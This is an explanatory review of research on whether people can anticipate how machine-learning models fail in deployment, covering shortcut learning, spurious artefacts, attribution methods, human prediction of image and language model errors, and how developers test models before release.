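# Can people foresee how AI models will fail in use, and can experts spot false explanations?

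## What are deployment failures, artefacts and explanations?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns from examples how to turn an input into an answer, instead of following rules written by a programmer. To build a model that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays, developers collect X-rays, label each one with the right answer, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers match the labels as often as possible. Deployment is the model's use in practice, where its predictions affect decisions, such as when a hospital uses it on new patients. A deployment failure occurs when a model that did well in testing does badly in deployment.

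### How a model comes to rely on the wrong thing

Training rewards a model only for matching the labels, so the model can learn to use any feature that goes with them. In chest X-rays, a shadow on the lung goes with illness, and a letter in the corner of the film may too. The letter is an artefact, a feature that comes from how people collected or recorded the data rather than from the thing the model is supposed to predict. Many artefacts do no harm. An artefact can cause failures when it is also a spurious feature, one that predicts the answer in the training data but has no connection to it that will hold in use. A model that relies on a spurious feature instead of the intended evidence has taken a shortcut.

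Spurious features need not be artefacts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that labels cows by detecting grass, which appears in most photographs of cows. The model then fails on a cow standing on a beach.

The fault goes by several names, and Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, complain that researchers who use one name seldom read those who use another. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but responded to signals unrelated to the sums.) According to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), there is no agreed formal definition. Even with one, nobody could identify the fault from the data alone, because the data contain only the correlation. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues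 (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, leave it to experts in the field where the model is used, such as physicians or fraud analysts, to decide whether a correlation is spurious. These experts can also disagree or be wrong.

Testing does not catch the fault because of how the test data are chosen. A score on the training examples is weak evidence, since the model may have memorised them, so developers set some data aside at random before training and score the model on that. A good score on this held-out test is evidence only of the model's average performance on future data from the same source. The random split makes the test fair, but it also means that every artefact appears in the test data at about the same rate as in the training data.

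Geirhos and colleagues show this with a toy problem. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but fell to random guessing when position no longer indicated the shape. The held-out test could not distinguish between at least three rules that would have passed it: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons were smaller.

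### The marker example

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 X-rays, half show illness. The hospital's marker appears on 90% of the ill patients' images and 10% of the healthy patients', perhaps because the ward for the seriously ill has its own machine. A model that uses only the marker, and nothing about the lungs, classifies every marked image as ill and every unmarked one as healthy. If 200 images are set aside at random for testing, they will contain about 100 ill patients, 90 of them with the marker, and 100 healthy ones, 90 of them without it. The model will classify about 180 correctly, a score of 90%.

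What happens elsewhere depends on the markers there, and simple arithmetic gives the results.

| Where the marker-only model runs | Ill patients found | Healthy patients cleared | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out test, same hospital | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| No markers, half the patients ill | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| A marker on every image, half the patients ill | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| No markers, one patient in ten ill | 0% | 100% | 90% |

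The last row shows the worst failure. The model classifies every patient as healthy, so it misses everyone who is sick, but its accuracy has not changed because most patients are healthy.

Suppose a second model uses the lungs and scores 88% on the held-out test. The developers would pick the marker model. If both scored 90%, the scores would give them no reason to prefer either. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) distinguish these two situations in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. In the first, the spurious feature carries information that the legitimate evidence lacks, so the best-scoring model has to use it. An example is the ink that doctors draw around skin lesions they already suspect. In the second, which they call underspecification, the legitimate evidence is enough for a top score, but the training data give no reason to prefer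 it. They trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers at the start of training, and found that models with equal held-out scores behaved differently on tests built to resemble practical conditions.

The usual remedy is external validation, which means testing a model on data from another place, period or device. Some models do much worse in these tests, while others lose little. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, reviewed six studies and found a median fall of about 0.03 in AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks ill patients above healthy ones (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). In one of the six, which tested a detector of neck fractures, the share of healthy patients correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%. They also cite an earlier review of 86 algorithms, 81% of which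 did worse on external data, nearly a quarter of them by 0.10 or more. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, a systematic review, includes a model using brain-wave recordings whose accuracy fell only from 92.5% to 90.2%, and one using speech whose AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.78.

A drop in a model's score at a second hospital does not prove that the model relied on a shortcut. The neck-fracture model was tested on older patients at its second site, and age alone may have made their scans harder to read. A model that does rely on a shortcut may also keep its score, since the second hospital may use the same markers as the first.

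Deleting an obvious artefact from a dataset may not help much. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection of real and fake news in which one news agency's name appears in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. Removing the name, along with duplicates and topic labels that also revealed the answer, lowered a simple classifier's score only from 0.99 to 0.98 out of 1, because the real articles differed from the fake ones in editorial style throughout. The same approach did little better than chance on a separate collection of fact-checked claims. Those claims are much shorter than articles, so the change of format may explain some of the drop.

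Newer and larger models still have this problem. Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues (2026), in *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images*, tested nine commercial models that answer questions about pictures. The models correctly reported the lesion on 82.9% to 88.8% of images that showed one. When the researchers painted over the lesion with matching tissue, the models still reported it on 41.1% to 61.6% of the images. Some erasures may have left traces, but the rate was still 43.3% on 20 that medical specialists accepted as clean. None of the models reported a lesion on a blank image, so they were using the picture, but not always the relevant part. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, found that open models answered 62.63% of medical image questions correctly with the image and 53.96% from the text alone.

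### Kinds of explanation

If a score cannot show which features a model relies on, researchers can try to inspect the model itself. They can do this directly with an interpretable model, whose whole working can fit on a page. For example, a model might predict a patient's risk by adding up values from one curve for age, one for blood pressure and so on, and a physician can read and dispute each curve. Most image models are neural networks with far too many internal numbers to inspect this way, so researchers compute a post hoc explanation, a simplified account produced after training.

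Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that relying on post hoc explanations is a mistake when the stakes are high. She argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, it could replace the model. She also denies that interpretable models are generally less accurate when the data consist of meaningful measurements, such as age or number of past arrests. She concedes that interpretability is harder even to define for images, where most of the known artefacts occur.

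The most common post hoc explanation is an attribution, a score for how much each part of the input contributed to a prediction. An attribution drawn as a heat map over an image is called a saliency map. "Contributed" can be defined in more than one way, as a simplified version of the marker example shows. Each X-ray has two features, the marker and the state of the lungs, and the lungs look diseased in all the ill patients and no others. The model outputs 1 for the half of the images that have a marker and 0 for the rest, so its average output is 0.5. For an ill patient with a marker it outputs 1, and the attribution must divide the extra 0.5 between the two features.

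The popular method SHAP is based on Shapley values, an idea from game theory. These are calculated by revealing the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much each one changes the expected output. This requires choosing what to assume about the features not yet revealed.

- The interventional answer is to draw it at random from the whole dataset. Revealing the lungs then never changes anything. The marker gets 0.5 and the lungs get 0.
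- The observational answer is to draw it from patients who match what is already known. Revealing diseased lungs first now lifts the expected output from 0.5 to 0.9, because 90% of ill patients have a marker. Averaged over both orders, the marker gets 0.3 and the lungs get 0.2.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the right choice depends on the purpose. The choice matters a good deal for catching a shortcut, because the observational version gives the lungs a reassuring score even when the model never uses them. Other methods involve similar choices. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods that ranked the same features for the same prediction. The median correlation between two methods' rankings was below 0.5, where 1 would mean full agreement.

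The interventional version got this small example right, but it offers no general guarantee. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods, including SHAP, whose scores add up to the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, and which score each feature separately when the model treats it separately. They proved that for models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, someone using these scores may do no better than random guessing at whether the output is sensitive to a given feature, because models with identical scores can behave quite differently. The proof concerns the worst case, but they also found failures on eight standard datasets. Their alternative is to change the input and run the model again. Erasing the marker from the 200 held-out images lowers the model's score to 50%, which shows that the model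 relies on the marker, but someone has to suspect the marker before they can run this test.

A concept score measures how far a whole class of predictions depends on an idea that a person has chosen, such as stripes for zebras. In the method from *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), the user supplies pictures of stripes and random pictures. A simple classifier finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates the two groups. The score is the share of zebra pictures for which a small step in that direction makes "zebra" more likely.

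Kim and colleagues checked the method with an experiment similar to the marker example. They wrote captions into photographs of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, trained networks on them, and then tested the networks on photographs without captions to see which had relied on the words. For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the picture even when the caption was always right, so an artefact in the data does not prove that a model uses it. The concept scores closely matched these results. But 50 online workers who studied saliency maps correctly identified whether the caption or the picture mattered more only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

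One can also trace a prediction back to the training data. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, estimate, without retraining the model each time, how a prediction would change if a given training example had been missing. If the marker model calls a healthy patient ill, the most influential examples ought to include marked images of ill patients, and an attentive reader might notice the marker they share.

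Even a perfect attribution, where the heat map for the marker model highlights only the marker, shows what the model used but not how the model used it. Rudin reproduces two nearly identical maps for one photograph, one offered as evidence for a Siberian husky and the other for a flute. The heat map also doesn't show whether the marker will mean the same thing at the next hospital. No calculation on the model can determine that, because it depends on how the next hospital labels its films.

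### Three tasks for people

Foreseeing a failure can mean predicting which cases a model will get wrong, thinking of a kind of failure before release, or recognising a spurious feature when shown it. Success at one is weak evidence of success at the others. In the user studies in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), people were best at spotting a forbidden feature when the explanations were most faithful to the model, but best at predicting the model's output under time pressure when the explanations were short.

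Predicting errors means judging single cases, as when a radiologist looks at an X-ray and says whether the model will get it right. Someone could learn to predict every error of the marker model at the first hospital and still not foresee its collapse at the second. Many experiments ask people to predict the model's output rather than whether it will be right, a task called forward simulation. When a model is usually right, people can do well by giving the true answer and ignoring the model, so *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) balanced the cases the model got right against those it got wrong.

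To foresee a failure before release, someone has to ask what would happen if the markers were gone, with nothing on the screen to prompt the question. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which compare groups of patients, change the source of the data or alter single inputs. A computer can run each test, but only after somebody has thought of which groups to compare or what to change.

To recognise a spurious feature, an inspector looks at a display, such as a heat map with a bright corner, and judges whether the model should be using that corner. An artefact is known if the inspector has been told to look for it, in which case she mostly has to confirm that the model relies on it. Unknown artefacts are harder to recognise. Adebayo and colleagues describe an engineer who has not been told about hospital tags and receives a finished knee arthritis model that relies on one.

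## Can people tell in advance which cases a model will get wrong?

Much of the evidence that people can predict a model's mistakes comes from adversarial images, which are built or altered to make an image-recognition network misclassify them. Some are ordinary photographs with a small share of their pixels changed. Others, known as fooling images, are patterns of lines or coloured static that look like nothing in particular to people, but that a network labels "baseball" or "armadillo" with high confidence. If people can guess these labels, intuition may help them anticipate errors, and networks may process images less differently from people than such errors suggest.

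### Guessing what an image model sees

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) ran eight online experiments with 1,800 people. They told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to guess those answers. In the first experiment, each participant saw 48 fooling images, each with two labels: the network's own and one taken at random from another image. Participants picked the network's label 74% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They still beat chance when the alternative was the network's second choice, such as "pretzel" against "bagel" for a round golden blob. They also did so for photographs with a noisy patch in one corner and for three-dimensional objects with an altered surface.

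In one version, Zhou and Firestone left the machine out of the instructions and asked only "What is this?" People agreed with the network about as often as before, so they may have just been looking for the label that fitted best, without reasoning about the network. Participants also knew that every picture had produced a surprising answer, so the task didn't test whether they could predict which pictures the network would get wrong.

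Nartker, Zhou and Firestone (2023), in *When will AI misclassify?*, tested whether people can predict these errors, using unaltered photographs that fool many different networks. A network may take a bird and its shadow for a sundial, for example, or a straw beach umbrella for a broom. In the first of five experiments, people accurately predicted which photographs the networks would and would not misclassify. In the next three, they also predicted what the wrong answer would be, which they could not have done just by picking out odd-looking pictures. The fifth showed the photographs one at a time in a continuous stream, which is closer to what a person supervising a model would face, and people could still predict the errors.

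Nartker and colleagues conclude that people can sense how hard a photograph is to classify. This helps them predict a network's errors when the network tends to misclassify the same images that people find hard. It would not help with the marker model, which fails on an unmarked X-ray of plainly diseased lungs, because that X-ray looks easy to a radiologist.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, had already disputed the earlier results on fooling images. They reanalysed Zhou and Firestone's data and objected that the original paper had mostly reported how many people beat chance, without saying by how much. In the experiments that offered all 48 labels at once, chance is one match in 48 images, so anyone who matched the network twice counted as agreeing with it. About 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing by this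 method. None of the 335 people in those experiments matched the network on even half of the images. Average agreement, which Dujmović and colleagues consider a better measure, was above chance throughout but often not by much.

| Pictures in Zhou and Firestone's experiments | Options | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, random alternative | 2 | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, network's second choice | 2 | 61.6% | 50% |
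| Fooling images, all labels shown | 48 | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static | 8 | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a noisy patch | 2 | 73.5% | 50% |
| Altered three-dimensional objects | 2 | 59.6% | 50% |

Agreement also varied widely around these averages. One fooling image looks like a chain-link fence, which is the label the network gave it, and people tended to agree with that label. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance.

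Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments. In the first, people chose from four labels for each of ten fooling images. They chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the other three came at random from the original set, against 25% for guessing. When the other three named objects that shared some visible feature with the image, agreement fell to 28.5%. For example, one image contains a fluorescent orange curve, and the network labels the image a volcano. People had to choose between volcano, lighter, missile and table lamp, all of which can contain an orange curve. The network was more than 99% confident in its label, even though its thousand categories included the other three.

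The choice of picture mattered as much. For the same ten categories, Dujmović and colleagues asked one group of people which of several fooling images looked most and least like the thing named. A second group agreed with the network far more often than chance on the images chosen as most similar and less often than chance on those chosen as least similar, though the network was equally confident about both. For newly generated images of coloured static, agreement was at chance overall and not significantly above chance for any single image.

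They had picked the competing labels by eye to make the task hard, so neither 28.5% nor 74% is a natural rate. Together, the two papers suggest that people guess by elimination. They notice a colour or a curve and rule out the labels that do not fit, which works only when the other options fit poorly. A person supervising a model in deployment usually has no list of possible errors to narrow down.

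People are slightly prone to some of the same errors as image models. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), people were very briefly shown photographs that had been altered to push networks towards a particular wrong answer. They chose that answer more often than when the same alteration was flipped upside down, which largely destroys its effect on networks. Sharing this tendency doesn't mean that people can foresee a model's errors. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (Liu et al., 2025) found that even image models with better overall accuracy than people differ from them in consistent ways, so a person's own sense of what is hard to see is an incomplete guide to where such a model will fail.

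### Judging a language model from a few answers

Language models respond to almost any request, and their users decide for themselves what to trust them with, usually after seeing them answer a few questions. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) describe this with a "human generalization function". The function takes a question, the model's answer and a second question, and returns how strongly a person believes, after seeing the first answer, that the model will get the second question right.

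To measure it, they asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked whether they wanted to revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, on questions from 79 kinds of task, without telling anyone which model was answering. For most random pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate. They learn little about a model's arithmetic, for example, from its correct answer about a television sitcom. The revisions they did make were regular enough that a small language model could predict, with an AUC of 0.81, whether a given answer would lead someone to revise. According to these predictions, people are more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one.

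A model that is at least as good as another on every question can still do worse on the questions people give it. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. Model A answers all arithmetic questions correctly and nothing else. Model B does the same and can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. Someone who tries A sees its limits, gives it only arithmetic, and gets no errors. Someone who tries B may reasonably assume that it can do single-variable calculus too. If they give it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it will get a third of them wrong.

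They then scored eight real models on how well people's beliefs would match their performance. Let *b* be a person's belief, from 0 to 1, that the model will answer a question correctly, and let *y* be 1 if it does and 0 if it does not. The score for the question is

*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*).

The first term rewards trust in right answers, and the second rewards distrust of wrong ones. The weight α sets how much mistakes matter. It is 1 for someone who uses the model whenever it seems more likely right than wrong, and 99 for someone who uses it only when 99% sure it is right. With scores rescaled to a maximum of 1, GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, came first at the 50% threshold with 0.569 and last at the 99% threshold with 0.379. Alpaca, a much smaller model, came last at 50% and first at 99%, with 0.392.

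The likely reason is that a capable model's good answers raise people's trust in it on related questions, some of which it will get wrong. When mistakes are serious, the harm from this misplaced trust outweighs the benefit of the extra right answers. In one case, the model Llama-2 correctly tracked a group of footballers as they swapped positions, which raised people's confidence in it on a nearly identical puzzle that it then failed.

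The argument is stronger than the ranking of the eight models, which are all now out of date. The first and last models differed by only 0.013 at the 99% threshold, and the beliefs came from a small language model imitating the survey answers, not from people deciding what to delegate.

When people generalise about what a model can do, they seem to rely largely on what they would find difficult themselves. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested this with 414 school mathematics problems, on which an early version of ChatGPT scored 82% and the average person 67%. How hard people found a problem did not predict whether ChatGPT solved it, but participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on the problems that people find harder. Difficulty affected these predictions about half as strongly as it affected predictions of another person's answers. Participants also lowered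 their expectations more after ChatGPT failed an easy problem than after it failed a hard one, and raised them more after it solved a hard problem than after it solved an easy one.

These habits make sense if ability is a single quantity, so that anyone who can do the hard problems can also do the easy ones. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) likewise found that people expect an AI system's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they are not.

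Experience does not reliably correct the assumption. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, participants decided 60 times whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI system, and saw the result each time. People succeeded on 78% of problems of one colour and 23% of the other, while the AI succeeded on 66% of both. The best policy was therefore to give the first colour to people and the second to the AI. When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34% of participants ended up giving it every problem, and 55% found the best policy. When the experimenters presented it as a plain black box, those shares were 15% and 73%. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

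The same assumption can also lead people to give up on a good model. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expectant parents some wrong answers from a parenting chatbot that was usually right. All the answers were equally useless, but some were more like a person's misunderstanding of the question. Asked which car seat to buy, a chatbot might explain where to install one or recommend baby food. Of the parents who saw the stranger mistakes, 39% asked for a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human ones.

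A more recent experiment casts some doubt on how much this affects behaviour. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) showed 577 people a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Each person watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. The experimenters placed the failures on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, which earned them $0.50 if it succeeded.

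More failures lowered the average bid, from $0.27 to $0.24 to $0.21. Bids did not differ significantly between failures on easy diagrams and failures on hard ones, but failures on easy diagrams lowered people's stated expectations of AI in general. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an inhuman pattern of errors if it is easy to see. The pattern was easy to see in this experiment because the diagrams appeared roughly in order of difficulty, but it would be harder to spot in ordinary use.

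People who had seen one failure and people who had seen five also made surprisingly similar bids, only six cents apart. At the success rate each group had seen in the demonstration, a chance to use the tool was worth $0.45 to the first group and $0.25 to the second. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and doubts about their ability to do so may have lowered the higher bids.

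### Errors on questions people find easy

The difficulty of a question for people did not predict the model's errors on Dreyfuss and Raux's mathematics problems, but Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) found in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* that it often does. They tested 32 language models, released between 2020 and 2023, on addition, anagrams, geography, science and the editing of texts and lists. For nearly all the models, accuracy fell as questions became harder for people. The results may differ partly because of the range of difficulty. The addition problems used numbers of one to a hundred digits, so the hardest were far beyond anything in a school test.

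However, there was almost no level of difficulty at which users could safely rely on the models, which failed even on some of the simplest questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. Older models often gave no usable answer, which at least warned the user. In such cases, newer models usually gave a plausible but wrong answer.

Zhou and colleagues also asked people to check the models' answers. People often accepted wrong answers, even on questions they knew were difficult. Their checking was reliable enough to be safe only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, where anyone can check the answer quickly.

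Newer models make far fewer errors, but how hard people find a question does not predict those errors much better than it did for older models. *Evaluating foundation models on official German medical licensing examinations* (2026) compared how difficult questions were for students and for models, using more than 3,200 questions from each of two examinations. The correlation was only moderate, at 0.32 for one examination and 0.33 for the other.

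*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly tested 18 current models on easy questions. It used 136 short questions that at least three out of four people could answer, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and three close variants of each, for a total of 544. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. A stricter test required a model to answer a question and its three variants correctly on four tries each, or sixteen correct answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

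The models were no more accurate on questions that all four people had solved (89% on average) than on those that only three had (93%). Both groups of questions were easy for people, so they differed little in human difficulty. But across 19 kinds of question, the models also tended to do worst on the kinds that people found easiest. People made the most mistakes in logical deduction, which the models almost always got right. The models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. Kelly and colleagues did not ask anyone to predict the models' errors, so these results concern how useful human difficulty is as a cue, not whether people would rely on it. They also selected questions that earlier models sometimes failed, which makes errors more common than in ordinary use.

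A user who sees a model miscount one picture also learns very little about whether it will miscount the next. When a model failed any of the four versions of a question, it usually failed only one, whereas a model that lacked the underlying ability should fail them together. Gemini 4 Carbon, one of the five best models, passed the sixteen-answer test on 80.5% of the sets, barely more than the 77.4% expected if its failures on the four versions were independent.

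Different models tended to fail on the same version of a question. In one set of four questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, which accounted for 78 of the 89 wrong attempts. One model's failure may therefore predict another's better than a person's sense that the question looks hard.

Errors are also hard to predict because they are rare. GPT-6.2 Astra gave a wrong answer on about 22 of every 1,000 tries. A supervisor who correctly flagged 80% of the wrong answers and passed 80% of the right ones would be doing impressively well by the standards of these experiments. In 1,000 tries, she would catch about 18 errors and raise about 196 false alarms, so only about one in twelve of the answers she flagged would be wrong. Someone who predicted that the model was always right would be correct 97.8% of the time but would not catch any errors.

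### Whether explanations help

An explanation could in principle give people information about the model that their own sense of a task's difficulty lacks. The results have been mixed. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) showed some participants heat maps over images that a network had already classified. The maps helped people notice some of the features the network was sensitive to, but gave them very limited help in predicting its output on new images. A person may notice that a network responds to wheels, for example, without knowing how it will weigh them against everything else in the next photograph.

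Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, found that attributions, which are heat maps of the image regions that influenced a prediction, help people foresee a model's output on some tasks but not others. Their 1,150 participants studied a model's predictions together with attributions, and then predicted its output on other images. Attributions helped when the model told huskies from wolves by the background, and when it sorted leaves by features that most people do not know, because they showed people which part of the image mattered. None of the attribution methods helped with a general image model that confused similar categories. When two kinds of fox differ slightly in the face, for example, people would already guess that the face matters, so a heat map over it gives them no new information.

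Results were similarly uneven with other kinds of data. *Evaluating Explainable AI*, the study that balanced right and wrong predictions, compared several methods on film reviews and on tables of personal data. One attribution method, LIME, improved people's predictions for the tables. People's ratings of an explanation's quality did not indicate whether it had helped them.

Examples may work better than heat maps alone, at least for experts. In *Explainable AI for Medical Imaging*, Folke, Yang and colleagues (2021) asked medical experts to predict how a model would classify chest X-rays that might show a collapsed lung. The explanations combined heat maps with a few other X-rays, chosen to help a viewer infer the model's decision. The experts predicted the model's decisions successfully, and were more willing to approve a decision when it was right than when it was wrong. They could do some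 of this without understanding the model, by reading the X-rays themselves and approving the answers that matched their own.

*Won't You See My Neighbor?* (Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues, 2022) tested 149 people, most of whom had no experience of such models. Participants looked at 60 photographs in three rounds of twenty. For each photograph, they said whether it had to do with baseball, predicted whether a classifier would label it as baseball, and then saw the classifier's label. In the second and third rounds, half of the conditions compared also showed participants, as an aid, the four photographs that the classifier's internal measurements placed closest to the one in question.

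By the last round, people with this aid correctly predicted the classifier's answer for 71.5% of the photographs, compared with 64% for people without it. Always predicting that the classifier would be right would have scored 70%, because the researchers had chosen photographs so that it was right on 14 out of every 20. That is about as well as people did with the aid, and better than they did without it. One participant wrote that the only thing that changed during the experiment was "my confusion". Others learned, for example, that the playing field and the uniforms mattered more to the classifier than bats and gloves.

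Seeing the classifier's four neighbours as well as the photograph made people slightly better at predicting the classifier but worse at judging the photograph for themselves. The neighbours often belonged to the other category, and people's accuracy at telling whether the photograph was about baseball fell from 98.9% in the first round to 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two. People who saw only the photograph were right about 98% of the time. A supervisor needs to be able to judge the photograph to recognise when the classifier has made an error.

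## Do testers think of the failures that matter before release?

A tester only needs to think of a kind of case that the model handles badly, collect some examples and run the model on them, not predict every error it will make. The hardest kinds to find are those where nothing in the model's output suggests a problem.

### Confident errors

Most classifiers give a confidence score with each answer, such as 0.97 for "cat". An unknown unknown is a wrong answer with a high score. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, give the example of a model trained on pictures of black dogs and of white or brown cats. Colour separates the two groups perfectly, so the model may learn to use only colour, in which case it will label a white dog a cat with high confidence. A wrong answer with a low score is a known unknown, since the user can tell from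 the score that the answer is uncertain.

The score comes from the same rule as the answer, so it cannot reveal the mistake about the white dog. If the rule treats white fur as strong evidence for "cat", white fur will also raise the score. Similarly, the marker model could label an ill patient without a marker "healthy" and give that answer a high score.

Developers often ask people to check the cases with the lowest confidence scores, where errors are most common. This finds borderline mistakes but misses the ones the model makes with high confidence. Checking random cases avoids that bias but takes far too long when the important cases are rare. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) gives the example of a classifier that keeps advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. If one page in 1,000 is hateful and the classifier is right about 95% of both hateful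 and harmless pages, reviewers would have to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that it had passed as harmless. They would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged.

Attenberg and colleagues instead paid online workers to look for pages that the classifier would get wrong, and had trusted reviewers judge the submissions. Early versions of the task paid the same bonus for any error. Workers mostly sent in harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find, and some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong about them. The final version had a separate task for hateful pages that the classifier had missed. It also paid more for errors the classifier made with higher confidence, up to 50 cents at full confidence.

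For comparison, reviewers did a standard check, reading a random sample of pages spread evenly across the confidence scores. The hate speech classifier was wrong on 9% of the pages in that sample and 27% of the pages that workers submitted. For a second classifier, which detected adult content, the figures were 16% and just over 25%. The classifier had been fully confident in a quarter of the errors that workers found, whereas most of the errors from the standard check were near misses.

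Attenberg and colleagues trained a new model on some of the errors the workers had found, to tell missed pages from wrongly flagged ones. It did well on the rest of those errors, so they must have had features in common. It did poorly on errors from the standard check, which suggests that the two methods find different kinds of mistake.

These results show that ordinary people can find confident errors, but not that they can foresee them. Workers saw the classifier's answer before they submitted a page, so they could proceed by trial and error. No one had a full list of the classifier's weaknesses, so we can't tell how many kinds the workers missed. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* gives workers more guidance. It derives readable rules that approximate how the model reaches its confident answers, and shows workers a rule as a challenge.

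Lakkaraju and colleagues leave the search to an algorithm and ask people only for the right answer to each case it selects. The algorithm starts with the cases to which the model has confidently given one particular label, such as "cat". It sorts them into groups with similar features and similar confidence scores, and gives each group a short description. It then picks one group at a time, draws a case from it, and asks a person for the true label. In the image experiment, a case that turned out to be an error earned 0.8 points, and a case that the model had got right cost 0.2, to reflect the effort of checking. After trying every group once, the algorithm always picks the group with the highest value of

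*r* + √(2 log *N* / *n*).

Here *r* is the average number of points the group has earned so far, *n* is how many of its cases people have checked, and *N* is the number checked in all groups. The first term is larger for groups that have already produced errors, and the second is larger for groups in which people have checked few cases. Older checks count for less, because each check leaves fewer cases in the group.

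They tested this on film reviews, factual and opinionated sentences, book reviews judged by a model trained on electronics reviews, and pictures of cats and dogs. When a fifth of the confident cases could be checked, the method did better on all four than checking cases at random, the least certain cases, or those least like the training data. On the pictures, it soon moved away from a group of white cats, which were in the model's training data, and concentrated on white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which were not.

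The method works only if errors come in clumps and the available features distinguish those clumps. Lakkaraju and colleagues note that otherwise no algorithm would do better than a blind search. Their own tests were favourable in this respect, because in three of the four they had created the errors by removing whole groups of examples from the training data. They also counted any score above 0.65 as confident, which is generous. A more basic limit is that the method can search only cases that somebody has already collected. If the pool contains no white dogs, the search will not find the problem with white dogs, and a tester would have to think of them unprompted.

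### What developers check

Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2023), in *Faulty or Ready?*, studied whether developers think of such cases. They interviewed 18 practitioners, each with at least three years' experience in industry or public organisations, and asked them to decide whether a model was ready for release. The model was meant to tell blind people which room they were in. A fictional intern had trained it on bright, professional pictures from the web, but users would take their own at home. The researchers had also planted spurious features in the training data. For example, all the living rooms had a television and none of the other rooms did.

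Most participants began with the model's errors on the test data and asked which rooms it confused. Only six were concerned about unknown unknowns. Only two, both very experienced with image models, suggested that ordinary changes in the pictures, such as poor light, might cause failures. Several others dismissed the issue because they would try to collect representative training data anyway.

Some participants examined which features the model used, expecting it to recognise a kitchen by its oven or fridge. Others did not know, or did not remember, that a model can get the right answer from the wrong feature. A few thought this did not matter as long as the answers were right. One said he no longer looked at the saliency maps once a model reached 99.9% accuracy. Participants with this view planned to test the model on pictures like those in deployment, where relying on a wrong feature should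 cause errors. That plan is reasonable if they can get such pictures, but contracts and privacy rules sometimes prevent it.

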